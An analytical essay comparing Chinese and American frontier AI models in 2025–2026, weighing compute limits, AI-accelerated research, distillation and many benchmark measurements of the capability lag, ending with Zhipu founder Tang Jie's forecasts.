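METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. The drop could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress,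 or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. It thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025, as Lorica notes. So even if AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by the autumn of 2026, its effect may have been much smaller when Tang spoke. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, but most of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

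OpenAI also reported faster work, but cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its measures of coding and experiments. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In a November follow-up, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents had completed, without help, 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they were given, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models. The evidence for a large acceleration is therefore strongest for Anthropic, and may not apply equally to other companies.

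Faster researchers still need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Research labour includes work by people and by AI. If AI doubles the labour and compute stays the same, progress is about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.55). If research compute doubles too, progress is twice as fast. METR (2026) guessed in a July note that researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as productive for research as a whole to go twice as fast, and the formula gives almost the same figure.

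Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had good reason to buy more research compute as its researchers became more productive. When that extra compute is counted, AI's own share of the acceleration falls below half. METR was confident that growth in *training* compute didn't explain the acceleration, but training the final model is a different use of chips from running experiments. If Tadepalli is right, a company that can't get more chips will lose much of the benefit of better AI assistants, so Lin's complaint and the speed-up from AI are closely connected.

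The assistants also use compute. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, or roughly $600,000 over a working year, and Udinmwen puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. A Chinese laboratory that already struggles to serve its customers would find it hard to give every researcher that much. Its researchers would also work with a weaker model, while Anthropic's can use one that the public doesn't yet have.

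How this affects the gap depends on how soon Chinese researchers get similar help. Suppose China was seven months behind in October 2025, when progress at the frontier became 1.9 times as fast, and China kept to the old pace. The lag would stay at seven months until about May 2026, because China would still be repeating progress from before the acceleration. After that it would grow by 1 − 1/1.9, or about 0.47 months every month, which is nearly six months a year. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, it would grow by between three and four months a year.

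But Chinese models are improving too. If they reach the level that sped up Anthropic's research seven months later than Anthropic's models did, and help Chinese researchers as much, China's research will speed up in the same way. China would then stay seven months behind, though the gap in scores would grow in the meantime. China's shortage of compute makes an equal speed-up unlikely, and if the acceleration keeps compounding, even a constant delay could matter a great deal. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. A country seven months behind would then miss most of the transition.

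### Known methods and forced efficiency

Several things help a country with less compute keep up, and the most important may be that finding a method takes much more compute than copying one. In the example above, the American company has 50 units of research compute. It could test fifty ideas at one unit each, and perhaps only one would work. Once the Chinese company knows which idea worked, it can reproduce it with its single unit.

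Yao described this pattern at the summit. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, is difficult, but once others had shown it was possible, Chinese teams were confident they could work it out within months. They were less willing to explore long-term memory or continual learning, where nobody knew whether a solution existed. He thought part of the difference was time, because OpenAI had started on this work in 2022 and Chinese companies in 2023. On this account, followers can stay close by copying but will usually arrive later.

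Chinese laboratories also learn from one another. Moonshot used DeepSeek's published designs instead of having to rediscover them, so the two companies got more from their research compute than if both had worked in secret. American companies publish less about their methods and probably repeat some of one another's failures. But they can also read the Chinese papers and apply the same methods with many more chips, so publication helps China less than it would if only Chinese companies benefited.

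Lin thought that scarcity encouraged efficiency, whereas rich companies sometimes waste chips on training that turns out not to be useful. In his keynote, Yang Zhilin of rival company Moonshot said that a training method called Muon had doubled what its models learned from a given amount of text. The company's Kimi Linear design ran six to ten times as fast as the usual approach and did better on long tasks.

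Companies have also found ways to serve customers with less compute. SemiAnalysis mentions processing many users' requests together in large batches, so that the chips spend less time fetching the same parameters from memory. Chinese companies also use different machines to read a request and write the answer, because the two stages strain the hardware in different ways. These methods help with the problem Lin described. If the Chinese company in the example could serve the same customers with half as much compute, its research compute would rise from 1 unit to 3, and the American advantage would fall from 50-fold to about 17-fold.

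A shortage doesn't guarantee such discoveries, and American companies also want to save compute. Lin asked whether innovation comes from the rich or the poor but didn't claim to know. He and Yao made different forecasts partly because Yao put more weight on how well Chinese teams use a few chips once someone else has found the method.

### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, is a more disputed way to save compute. The stronger model may have learned to solve a problem through many failed attempts, but the weaker one can learn from a successful answer without repeating all of them.

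Ostrovsky cites Heim's expectation that the gap would be bigger without distillation, as well as users' reports that a DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT. These reports are weaker evidence of distillation than they seem, because the web contains many conversations with ChatGPT, and a model trained on enough of them could call itself ChatGPT even if its developer never queried ChatGPT directly.

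In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek's researchers later said, during *Nature*'s review of their R1 paper, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but they acknowledged that its underlying model had been exposed to AI-generated text on the web. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using large numbers of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. DeepSeek's earlier reply concerned a different model and doesn't settle that accusation.

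Nobody has shown how much worse Chinese models would be without distillation. A large collection of answers may be only a small part of a company's training data, but a few good examples of difficult work can be more useful than a lot of ordinary text. Training two otherwise identical models, one with the distilled answers and one without, would help measure the difference, but only the companies could easily do this.

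Distillation also depends on access to the model being copied. By November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) listed export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese laboratories. If the crackdown works, the gap could widen even if neither country's compute changed, because Chinese developers would have to spend more of their own compute finding solutions they could previously copy.

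### How much compute explains

Greater computing power is a good reason to expect the United States to lead, but it does not explain the size of the lead well. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the Interconnects newsletter, was surprised that closed models' lead over open-weight ones had not grown in line with differences in compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) forecast that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, while the United States kept its advantage in total compute.

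A rough calculation shows why Lambert's surprise is reasonable. The panel's moderator, Li Guangmi, said that compute at each leading company grows about tenfold a year. If a model's ability depended only on compute, a country with a twentieth as much would be as far behind as the time it takes for compute to grow twentyfold:

time lag = log 20 / log 10 = 1.3 years, or about 16 months.

The average Chinese lag since 2023 has been about seven months, which by the same formula corresponds to only about a fourfold difference in compute. The mismatch is larger if compute grows more slowly than Li said, since fourfold growth a year would give an expected lag of 26 months. Either Chinese companies have more usable compute than Lin's estimate suggests, or copying, efficiency and distillation have made up for much of the difference.

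Tadepalli's formula has the same problem. With equal research labour and 50 times as much research compute, American software progress should be nearly six times as fast as China's (50^0.45). If all progress were software progress, China would fall about ten months further behind every year. The formula assumes each company must make its own discoveries, so it leaves out what followers learn from leaders.

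By this calculation, a twentyfold difference in compute produces a constant lag, not the widening one Tang warned of, if both countries' compute grows at the same rate. The lag grows only if the ratio grows, if the leader gets more out of its compute, or if followers lose access to the leader's methods and answers. Huawei's memory shortage might eventually raise the ratio for new chips from 26 to 100. An increase of that size in the overall ratio would lengthen the expected lag by about seven months, but older and imported chips would delay the effect.

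In January 2026, Lin's argument was a better explanation of why China had not caught up than of why it might be falling further behind. AI-accelerated research has since made a widening gap more plausible, because it benefits companies that have both the best internal models and the chips to run them. How much it widens the gap will depend on whether Chinese laboratories can get the same help from their own models a few months later, with far less compute to run them.

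## What measurements of the gap show

Compute and AI-assisted research are reasons to expect the gap to widen. Test scores can show whether it widened between the models people could use. Some measurements compare China with the United States, and others compare open-weight models with closed ones.

### The year before Tang spoke

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American. Epoch estimates that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months up to December 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The lag reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

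An average over three years can't show whether the gap was growing in January 2026. But Epoch AI also publishes the score of each model, which makes it possible to compare a leading American model with the best Chinese one on particular dates:

| Date | American model | Chinese model | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2025 | o3-mini, 141.0 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.3 | 1.7 points |
| 30 April 2025 | o3, 146.8 | Qwen3-235B, 139.4 | 7.4 points |
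| 25 July 2025 | Grok 4, 147.4 | Qwen3-235B (July version), 145.3 | 2.2 points |
| 10 January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, 154.0 | Qwen3-Max, 145.3 | 8.7 points |
| 27 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.2 | Kimi K2.5, 148.2 | 6.0 points |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.7 | Kimi K2.5, 148.2 | 9.5 points |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.4 | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 | 7.8 points |

The first four rows use Epoch AI's scores from December 2025, and the other three use its revised scores from May 2026. The revision reduces the gap on the day of Tang's speech from 8.7 points to 7.7.

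On these scores, the gap widened a great deal in the half-year before Tang spoke. The best Chinese score hardly changed between July and January, while the best American score rose by more than six points. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max only matched the company's July model, and new models from Moonshot and DeepSeek did no better. Zhipu's newest model, GLM-4.7, was almost ten points behind GPT-5.2 Pro.

The widening is much harder to see over a longer period, because the gap grows when an American company releases a better model and shrinks when a Chinese company responds with its own. The gap grew about fivefold between the release of R1 in January 2025 and Tang's speech. But ten days before R1's release, it was almost the same size as at the time of the speech, with OpenAI's o1 8.2 points ahead of DeepSeek's best model in Epoch AI's data from October 2025. Seventeen days after the speech, Moonshot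 released Kimi K2.5 and the gap shrank again.

The time lag on the day of the speech is uncertain. In the December data, no Chinese model had come within a point of OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, so China was almost nine months behind. In the May data, DeepSeek-V3.2 is within a point of both o3 and Grok 4, and the first clearly better American model is GPT-5, released in August 2025, so the lag is about five months. Revisions of one or two points, well within the margin of error, were enough to change China's lag from longer than its average to shorter. In both versions, the lag was longer than the four-month minimum since 2023.

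Other evidence available in January also supported Tang's warning, though less directly. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and judged it the most capable Chinese model yet, but still behind the leading American ones. In its December report on V3.2, the Chinese developer DeepSeek wrote that the gap between open and closed models appeared to be widening, although this was a comparison of release types, not countries.

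Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models had lagged behind closed ones by an average of about three months since 2023 (3.5 before rounding, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.3). This is shorter than the seven-month average lag for Chinese models, partly because it counts American open-weight models. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model for a while in 2024, when Chinese models were well behind. Epoch AI also counted an open-weight model as having caught up if its score was not significantly lower than the closed model's, a more generous rule than the one-point difference allowed in the comparison of countries.

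### "Effectively closed" and four months behind

Stanford's AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed" in April 2026, based on a 39-point difference in Arena ratings. Stanford HAI also reported that DeepSeek-R1 had trailed the best American model by only 5 points in February 2025, when voters would have been almost equally likely to prefer either. On Stanford's own data, the gap had therefore grown in the thirteen months before the report. "Effectively closed" describes its size reasonably well if a reader cares about what ordinary users notice, but wrongly suggests that it was shrinking. The gap between open-weight and closed models had also widened, from 7 points in August 2024 to 49.

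Another weakness of Arena as evidence about the best models is that a high rating may partly reflect how well a company has adapted to the site's voters. Stanford HAI cites a 2025 analysis in which Singh and colleagues found that companies could try out several variants of a model on the site, and that more data from Arena-style votes improved a model's results on tests derived from Arena. Such adaptation could inflate the ratings of models from either country.

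In May, Epoch AI updated its comparison of open and closed models. Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months and 8 ECI points behind. These two numbers seem inconsistent. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year, a four-month lag should correspond to only 4.7 points.

Most of the mismatch comes from how Epoch AI treats uncertainty. To calculate the time lag, it repeatedly drew random samples from all the benchmark results and recalculated every model's score. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these samples. A model could therefore count as caught up even if the best estimate of its score was still several points lower. Epoch AI calculated the 8-point gap by subtracting one best estimate from the other, without allowing for uncertainty.

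When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six. At 14 points a year, six months is equivalent to 7 points, one less than the 8-point score gap. That difference may not need explaining, since the interval for the score gap runs from 7 to 11. Six months is the better figure to compare with the 8-point gap, and four months is better read as the shortest lag the data allow.

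Epoch AI described the new gap as slightly larger than the one it found in October, which averaged three months and 7 points. This is weak evidence of widening, because the October figures are averages over almost three years while the May figures cover five months, and the later values fall well within the October intervals. From January to April 2026, the country comparison in the table above shows large swings and no clear change.

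### Public and held-out tests

The measurements so far rely largely on public benchmarks, which understate the gap if Chinese developers tune their models to the benchmarks more heavily than American developers do.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is the best test of this. DeepSeek's own results made the model look about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out roughly two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found that it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not have picked them because DeepSeek did badly on them.

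CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields and gave each field equal weight. It then estimated each model's capability with a method similar to the ECI's. Two of the nine benchmarks were held-out tests. One was PortBench, which CAISI wrote to test whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. The other was a set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles available only to a few organisations.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
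|---|---|---|
| PortBench (held-out) | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 79% | 74% |
| Three mathematics competitions | 96–100% | 96–97% |

DeepSeek was more than 30 points behind on both held-out tests, but only about 4 points behind on average on the six public tests of software, science and mathematics. Tuning to the public tests may explain the difference, as may the mathematics competitions, which both models had nearly solved, leaving little room for a gap. Difficulty also seems to matter, because DeepSeek fell 39 points short on the hacking challenges even though CAISI has made them public, so the difference should not be attributed to secrecy alone.

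CAISI wrote that the American frontier "tends to lead the PRC frontier by roughly 8 months", which describes a fairly steady lag. It did not find that China is falling further behind, though people sometimes cite the figure as evidence of that.

The most useful source for a trend is the analysis mentioned earlier, which put open-weight models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on held-out ones. It used nine public and eight held-out benchmarks and divided each into levels, usually 5 percentage points apart. For each level, it measured how many months passed between the first closed model reaching it and the first open-weight model doing so. R1, for example, reached several levels about 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

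The measured lag was shortest around R1's release in January 2025 and had been growing since. The held-out and public benchmarks showed nearly the same trend, although they had no tests in common. Restricting the comparison to Chinese open-weight models made little difference for any date after July 2024. The growing lag is the strongest direct support for Tang's claim in any of the measurements, and the time lag is harder to widen than the score gap.

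The analysis has several limitations. Its 17 benchmarks gave only about 110 usable comparisons, and an AI model made many of the first judgements about which ones to include. Testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty installation can lower a model's score. OpenAI has had access to some of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the analysis counts as held-out, and this may have raised American scores. The results also predate Kimi K3.

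CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on its own machines with the settings DeepSeek recommended, and it reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA Diamond before trusting the other results. Faulty hosting therefore can't explain CAISI's result for the model.

CAISI tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in the summer. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's overall performance matched that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Zhipu had ranked the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but on PortBench it scored 42 per cent, against 61 for Opus 4.8 and 78 for GPT-5.5, and was no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

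The lag on CAISI's measure fell from about eight months in April to about six in June. Part of the fall may be due to the choice of benchmarks. For GLM-5.2, CAISI listed benchmarks in only four fields and left out abstract reasoning, where ARC-AGI-2 had lowered DeepSeek's result considerably. Results on PortBench, the only held-out test in both evaluations, showed no sign that the gap had narrowed.

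### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) opened by saying America's "commanding lead" was gone. K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). It also placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best general model until June, in Arena's broader ranking, and cost 40 per cent less.

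K3 did nearly as well in other rankings. It scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) had put the best open-weight models 6 points behind GPT-5.5 in April, so the gap had halved in under three months. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert judged that open models had not been so close to the frontier since DeepSeek's R1. He thought K3 was a different kind of achievement, because DeepSeek had been very quick to adopt a new method, while Moonshot had scaled up known methods and executed them well.

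Moonshot's own results covered 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's count. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or the ability to work as an agent. None tested hacking, biology or very long texts, and they included little serious mathematics. The results show that K3 could compete with the best American models at coding, but they don't establish how capable it is in general.

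The measured gap depends heavily on the index. On Artificial Analysis scores, scaling01 put K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, compared with the 4.4 to 5.3 months on the preliminary ECI score. Agent tasks and short coding tasks, which are K3's strengths, make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index. The ECI includes FrontierMath, where K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. FrontierMath is also harder to tune for, because Epoch AI keeps most of the problems private.

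Forecasts also depend on the index. When scaling01 fitted trend lines to each country's best models, Chinese models were projected to overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on the ECI. The trend lines put the lag at 2.9 months on Artificial Analysis and 6.1 months on the ECI. Both lags are longer than K3's own because K3 was better than the Chinese trend predicted, though one model isn't enough to show whether the trend had changed.

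Whether the gap is widening also depends on which companies are compared. On the ECI, Zhipu's best score was rising by 16.2 points a year, faster than OpenAI's (14.3) and Moonshot's (13.8). Anthropic's was rising by 18.1 points a year, even excluding the restricted model Claude Mythos Preview. If those rates continued, Zhipu would slowly gain on OpenAI and fall further behind Anthropic.

K3's preliminary score of 155.5 was 4.5 points below Fable 5's 160. By this measure, the gap between the two countries' public models had shrunk by more than 3 points since April and was about half its size on the day Tang spoke. Axios was therefore right that China had gained ground quickly but wrong that the American lead had disappeared. Axios also noted that American companies were about to release newer models.

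### Cybersecurity

Governments test hacking ability more thoroughly than most other skills, because a model that can find and exploit software flaws may be dangerous. Their results are a useful check on the general indices.

In July, before it had tested K3, Britain's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared open-weight and closed models. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. It also tested the models on simulated company networks, where an attack takes many steps and an early mistake can end it. On these networks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

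The institute put the overall lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This evidence of narrowing is more reliable than a comparison of two organisations' estimates because a single evaluator used the same tasks. But GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models released before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were two of the largest jumps the institute had seen. It was still unknown how long Chinese companies would take to match those jumps.

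A first indication came from Kimi K3, which UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested jointly and found to be well behind the leading American models, though better than GLM-5.2. The ExploitBench test starts from known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far a model gets in turning each into a working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that K3 scored 32 per cent and the leading American models averaged 76 per cent. K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models 28.5.

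ExploitBench is public, so this result again shows that a large gap can appear without a held-out test. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so ordinary users would see less of the models' hacking ability. The Decoder suggested that distillation could explain the pattern. Anthropic blocks Claude from answering advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn coding but not hacking.

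In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a new estimate of six to seven months for the lag in cybersecurity, with Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. The British estimate of four to seven months came from different tests, so the two figures don't show that the lag had grown. A September item on the same list put open-weight models about seven months behind at working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture. Because this task has little to do with hacking or the usual coding benchmarks, the result suggests that a lag of about half a year is fairly common outside the skills that developers compete on most.

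The cybersecurity estimate was soon out of date. A week later, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Its predecessor, K3, had scored 33. Most of K3's weakness on that test had therefore disappeared within about three months, even though Moonshot had limited the new model's hacking ability.

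### Catching up faster, and what users prefer

In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argued in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that no single set of benchmarks can cover the whole history of language models, because each set becomes too easy after a few years. They therefore divided that history into three periods (early scaling, reasoning and agents), chose popular benchmarks for each, and measured how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each period.

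In the reasoning period, Chinese models took 8.5 months to catch up, from o1-preview in September 2024 to an updated R1 in May 2025. In the agentic period, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues concluded that the catch-up time had halved with each new period.

Three periods are very few to base a law on, and the halving depends on choices that could have been different. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the benchmarks used, and GLM-5.2 took six months to match GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2 had marked the start of the agentic period, the catch-up time would have fallen by less than a third. The original R1 also beat o1-preview on the ECI only four months after o1-preview came out. By that count, the catch-up time hasn't shortened at all since the reasoning period.

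Their method also leaves out how much closed models improve in the meantime. Suppose a Chinese company matches January's best American model in May, but American companies have released two better ones by then. The catch-up took only four months, but China may still be as far behind as before. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic released a leading model every 51 days on average in the agentic period, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning period.

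Their own preference between models is more telling than the halving. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their benchmarks for agents, but they still preferred Fable for everyday use. They attributed this to Anthropic's better products, such as its coding tool Claude Code, and to the limits of benchmarks, particularly public ones that developers can imitate in training. Tang also doubts whether high scores make a model more useful.

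The preference of one firm's staff is not a measurement, and some of it concerns the software around the model, but there are reasons to think it is widely shared. Companies with many business customers learn from them which tasks their models fail at, and one speculation in the 17-benchmark analysis is that the gap in real work is therefore larger than even held-out tests show. scaling01 also thought the scores made Chinese models look better than they are, because most indices ignore how much text a model must generate to reach an answer.

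Practitioners' experience doesn't support a widening gap, though. Cloutier and colleagues wrote that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, whereas K3 and GLM-5.3 could handle many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich. By their account, the gap in usefulness was large when R1 came out and has shrunk since, even though the gap in scores was smallest then. R1's scores may have made the gap look smaller than it was, in which case part of the widening since January 2025 comes from later scores reflecting the gap more accurately.

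The Chinese models were cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one long run on the British institute's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and little more than a dollar with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A buyer who compares what each model can do for the same money will find a smaller gap than an evaluator who gives every model the same number of tokens. The price difference matters for the market, but Tang was warning about how capable the models were.

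### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked higher against the frontier than K3 or any other open-weight model had before. Willison, a programmer who writes about new models, reported that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. K3 had scored 57 in July, but the index had apparently become harder by October, since Fable models also fell from 60 to 53.

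American companies released stronger models in November. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) calculated from Artificial Analysis scores that K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. It put Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, about six months behind.

Raschka's three-month lag for K3.1 Pro is about twice the lag that scaling01 found for K3 on Artificial Analysis scores in July, but the difference may be due to timing rather than China falling further behind. While scaling01 measured K3 the day after its announcement, K3.1 Pro was already six weeks old when Raschka's article appeared. If Raschka measured up to the date of the article, the three months include those six weeks, and K3.1 Pro was only about a month and a half behind when it came out, almost exactly like K3.

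### Why the measurements disagree

| Measurement | Comparison | Date | Lag or score gap | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ECI | Open and closed | October 2025 | 3 months, 7 points | None given |
| Epoch AI, ECI | China and US | December 2025 | 7 months on average | Score gap wider than in July 2025 |
| Stanford HAI, Arena | China and US | March 2026 | 39 points | Wider than in February 2025 |
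| CAISI, partly held-out | China and US | April 2026 | 8 months | Roughly steady |
| Epoch AI, ECI | Open and closed | January–May 2026 | 4 months, 8 points | Slightly wider |
| 17 benchmarks, public | Open and closed | Before Kimi K3 | 4–6 months | Wider since January 2025 |
| 17 benchmarks, held-out | Open and closed | Before Kimi K3 | 8–10 months | Wider since January 2025 |
| CAISI, partly held-out | China and US | June 2026 | 6 months | Narrower, on fewer fields |
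| AISI, hacking | Open and closed | July 2026 | 4–7 months | Narrower than in 2025 |
| scaling01, ECI | China and US | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months | Narrower than in January |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis | China and US | July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 months | Narrowing |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Open and closed | August 2026 | 4.8–6 months to catch up | Narrowing |
| Epoch AI, hacking | Open and closed | October 2026 | 6–7 months | None given |
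| Raschka, Artificial Analysis | Open and closed | December 2026 | 3 months | None given |

Much of the disagreement about the size of the gap comes from the choice of tests. The shortest lags measured in 2026, one to three months, all come from the Artificial Analysis index, which gives a lot of weight to coding and agents, two areas Chinese developers have concentrated on. Lags of six months or more are common on held-out tests, hacking and unusual tasks such as furniture assembly.

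Rules for ties matter almost as much. A stricter rule alone raised Epoch AI's lag for early 2026 from four months to six.

The measurements disagree about whether the gap is widening mostly because they cover different periods. Those that show it widening cover the period from R1 to the spring of 2026, while most of those that show it narrowing include the Chinese models of April to July, so both can be correct. On the ECI, the gap between public models grew in the second half of 2025, fluctuated in early 2026 and had shrunk by July. The exception is hacking, where the British institute found that the lag was already shorter for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April than for the models of 2025.

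Nobody has repeated the 17-benchmark analysis with K3 or K3.1 Pro, so held-out tests could still change this assessment. If the two models have closed the gap only on public tests, it may still be widening on held-out ones, as Tang warned. K3's poor result on FrontierMath is a reason to take that possibility seriously, though the jump in K3.1 Pro's hacking score casts doubt on it.

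## What Tang Jie and Zhipu said and did afterwards

In June 2026, five months after warning that the gap might be widening, Tang predicted that China would soon match Anthropic's best public model. Shortly before, he had published an essay with a better argument for a widening gap than the one he gave in January.

### The essay on models that train themselves

Tang posted the essay, "The Shift to Long-Horizon Tasks", on X. AI Frontline published the full text in *智谱创始人唐杰透露*, an article on the Chinese portal NetEase. The article mentions Claude Opus 4.7, which was released in April, and gives Zhipu's share price four months after the listing, so it probably dates from May.

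Tang expected the year's main advance to be in long tasks, such as hunting for software flaws around the clock. To do these, models would need memory, continual learning and the ability to judge their own work. He wrote that he used to think these abilities would take years of research and new paradigms, but engineering tricks were now achieving much of the same effect. For example, models that could take in a million tokens had less need for a separate memory, and a company that updated its model every week would in effect have continual learning. Getting models to judge their own work was still the hardest part.

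The last stage would be a model that trains itself. Tang suspected that Claude might already be writing its own code, cleaning its data, generating more data and training on the result. He wrote that this might waste compute but would save people's time, and that rapid iteration "is what creates the cognitive gap between leaders and followers." He also repeated a rumour that Anthropic would have a cluster of two million chips the next year, and guessed that the cluster was for self-training.

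Tang was speculating about a competitor, and "cognitive gap" could mean a gap in what the developers know or in what their models can do. But the essay explains why the lead could grow, which his January argument did not: the leader's models can help it build their successors faster. METR's study of Anthropic later that year supports the claim about speed, although AI that helps researchers is still far from a model that trains itself.

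### The exchange with Elon Musk

In the week of 15 June, Musk replied to a post on X about when China might produce a rival to Claude Fable 5. Tom's Hardware's *CEO of Chinese Anthropic rival tells Elon Musk that China will have* (2026) quotes his estimate as "Probably Q1", meaning the first quarter of 2027. Tang answered, "won't take that long."

The headline of Shen's *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026* turns this into a promise for 2026. That is a natural reading, since anything sooner than the first quarter of 2027 falls in 2026, but Tang named no date and could also have meant early in that quarter. He named no test for judging the new model and didn't say that Zhipu would build it, though Tom's Hardware took him to mean that.

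Nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5 when Tang made his forecast. The American government had barred foreign nationals from using it three days after its release, and Anthropic had withdrawn it everywhere because it could not guarantee compliance. Zhipu launched GLM-5.2 a few days later and wrote in a post that "Frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

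Tang had some grounds for confidence. GLM-5.2 ranked second to Fable 5 on Code Arena's front-end coding list. It was the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark, according to *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026). But front-end coding is a narrow skill, and in CAISI's broader tests GLM-5.2 matched a six-month-old American model.

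He also had a stronger reason to sound optimistic than in January. Zhipu's shares, sold at HK$116.20 in the listing, stood at about HK$1,090 when AI Frontline published the essay. On 22 June the company's market value passed HK$1 trillion, according to Feng's *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (2026). Two days later, with the shares up 2,000 per cent since the listing, The Business Times' *Zhipu said to weigh multibillion-dollar share sale in Hong Kong after* (2026) reported that Zhipu was considering selling more shares. On 26 June the shares lost over 15 per cent and dropped below HK$2,000, according to 第一财经's *智谱跌超15% 股价跌破2000港元* (2026).

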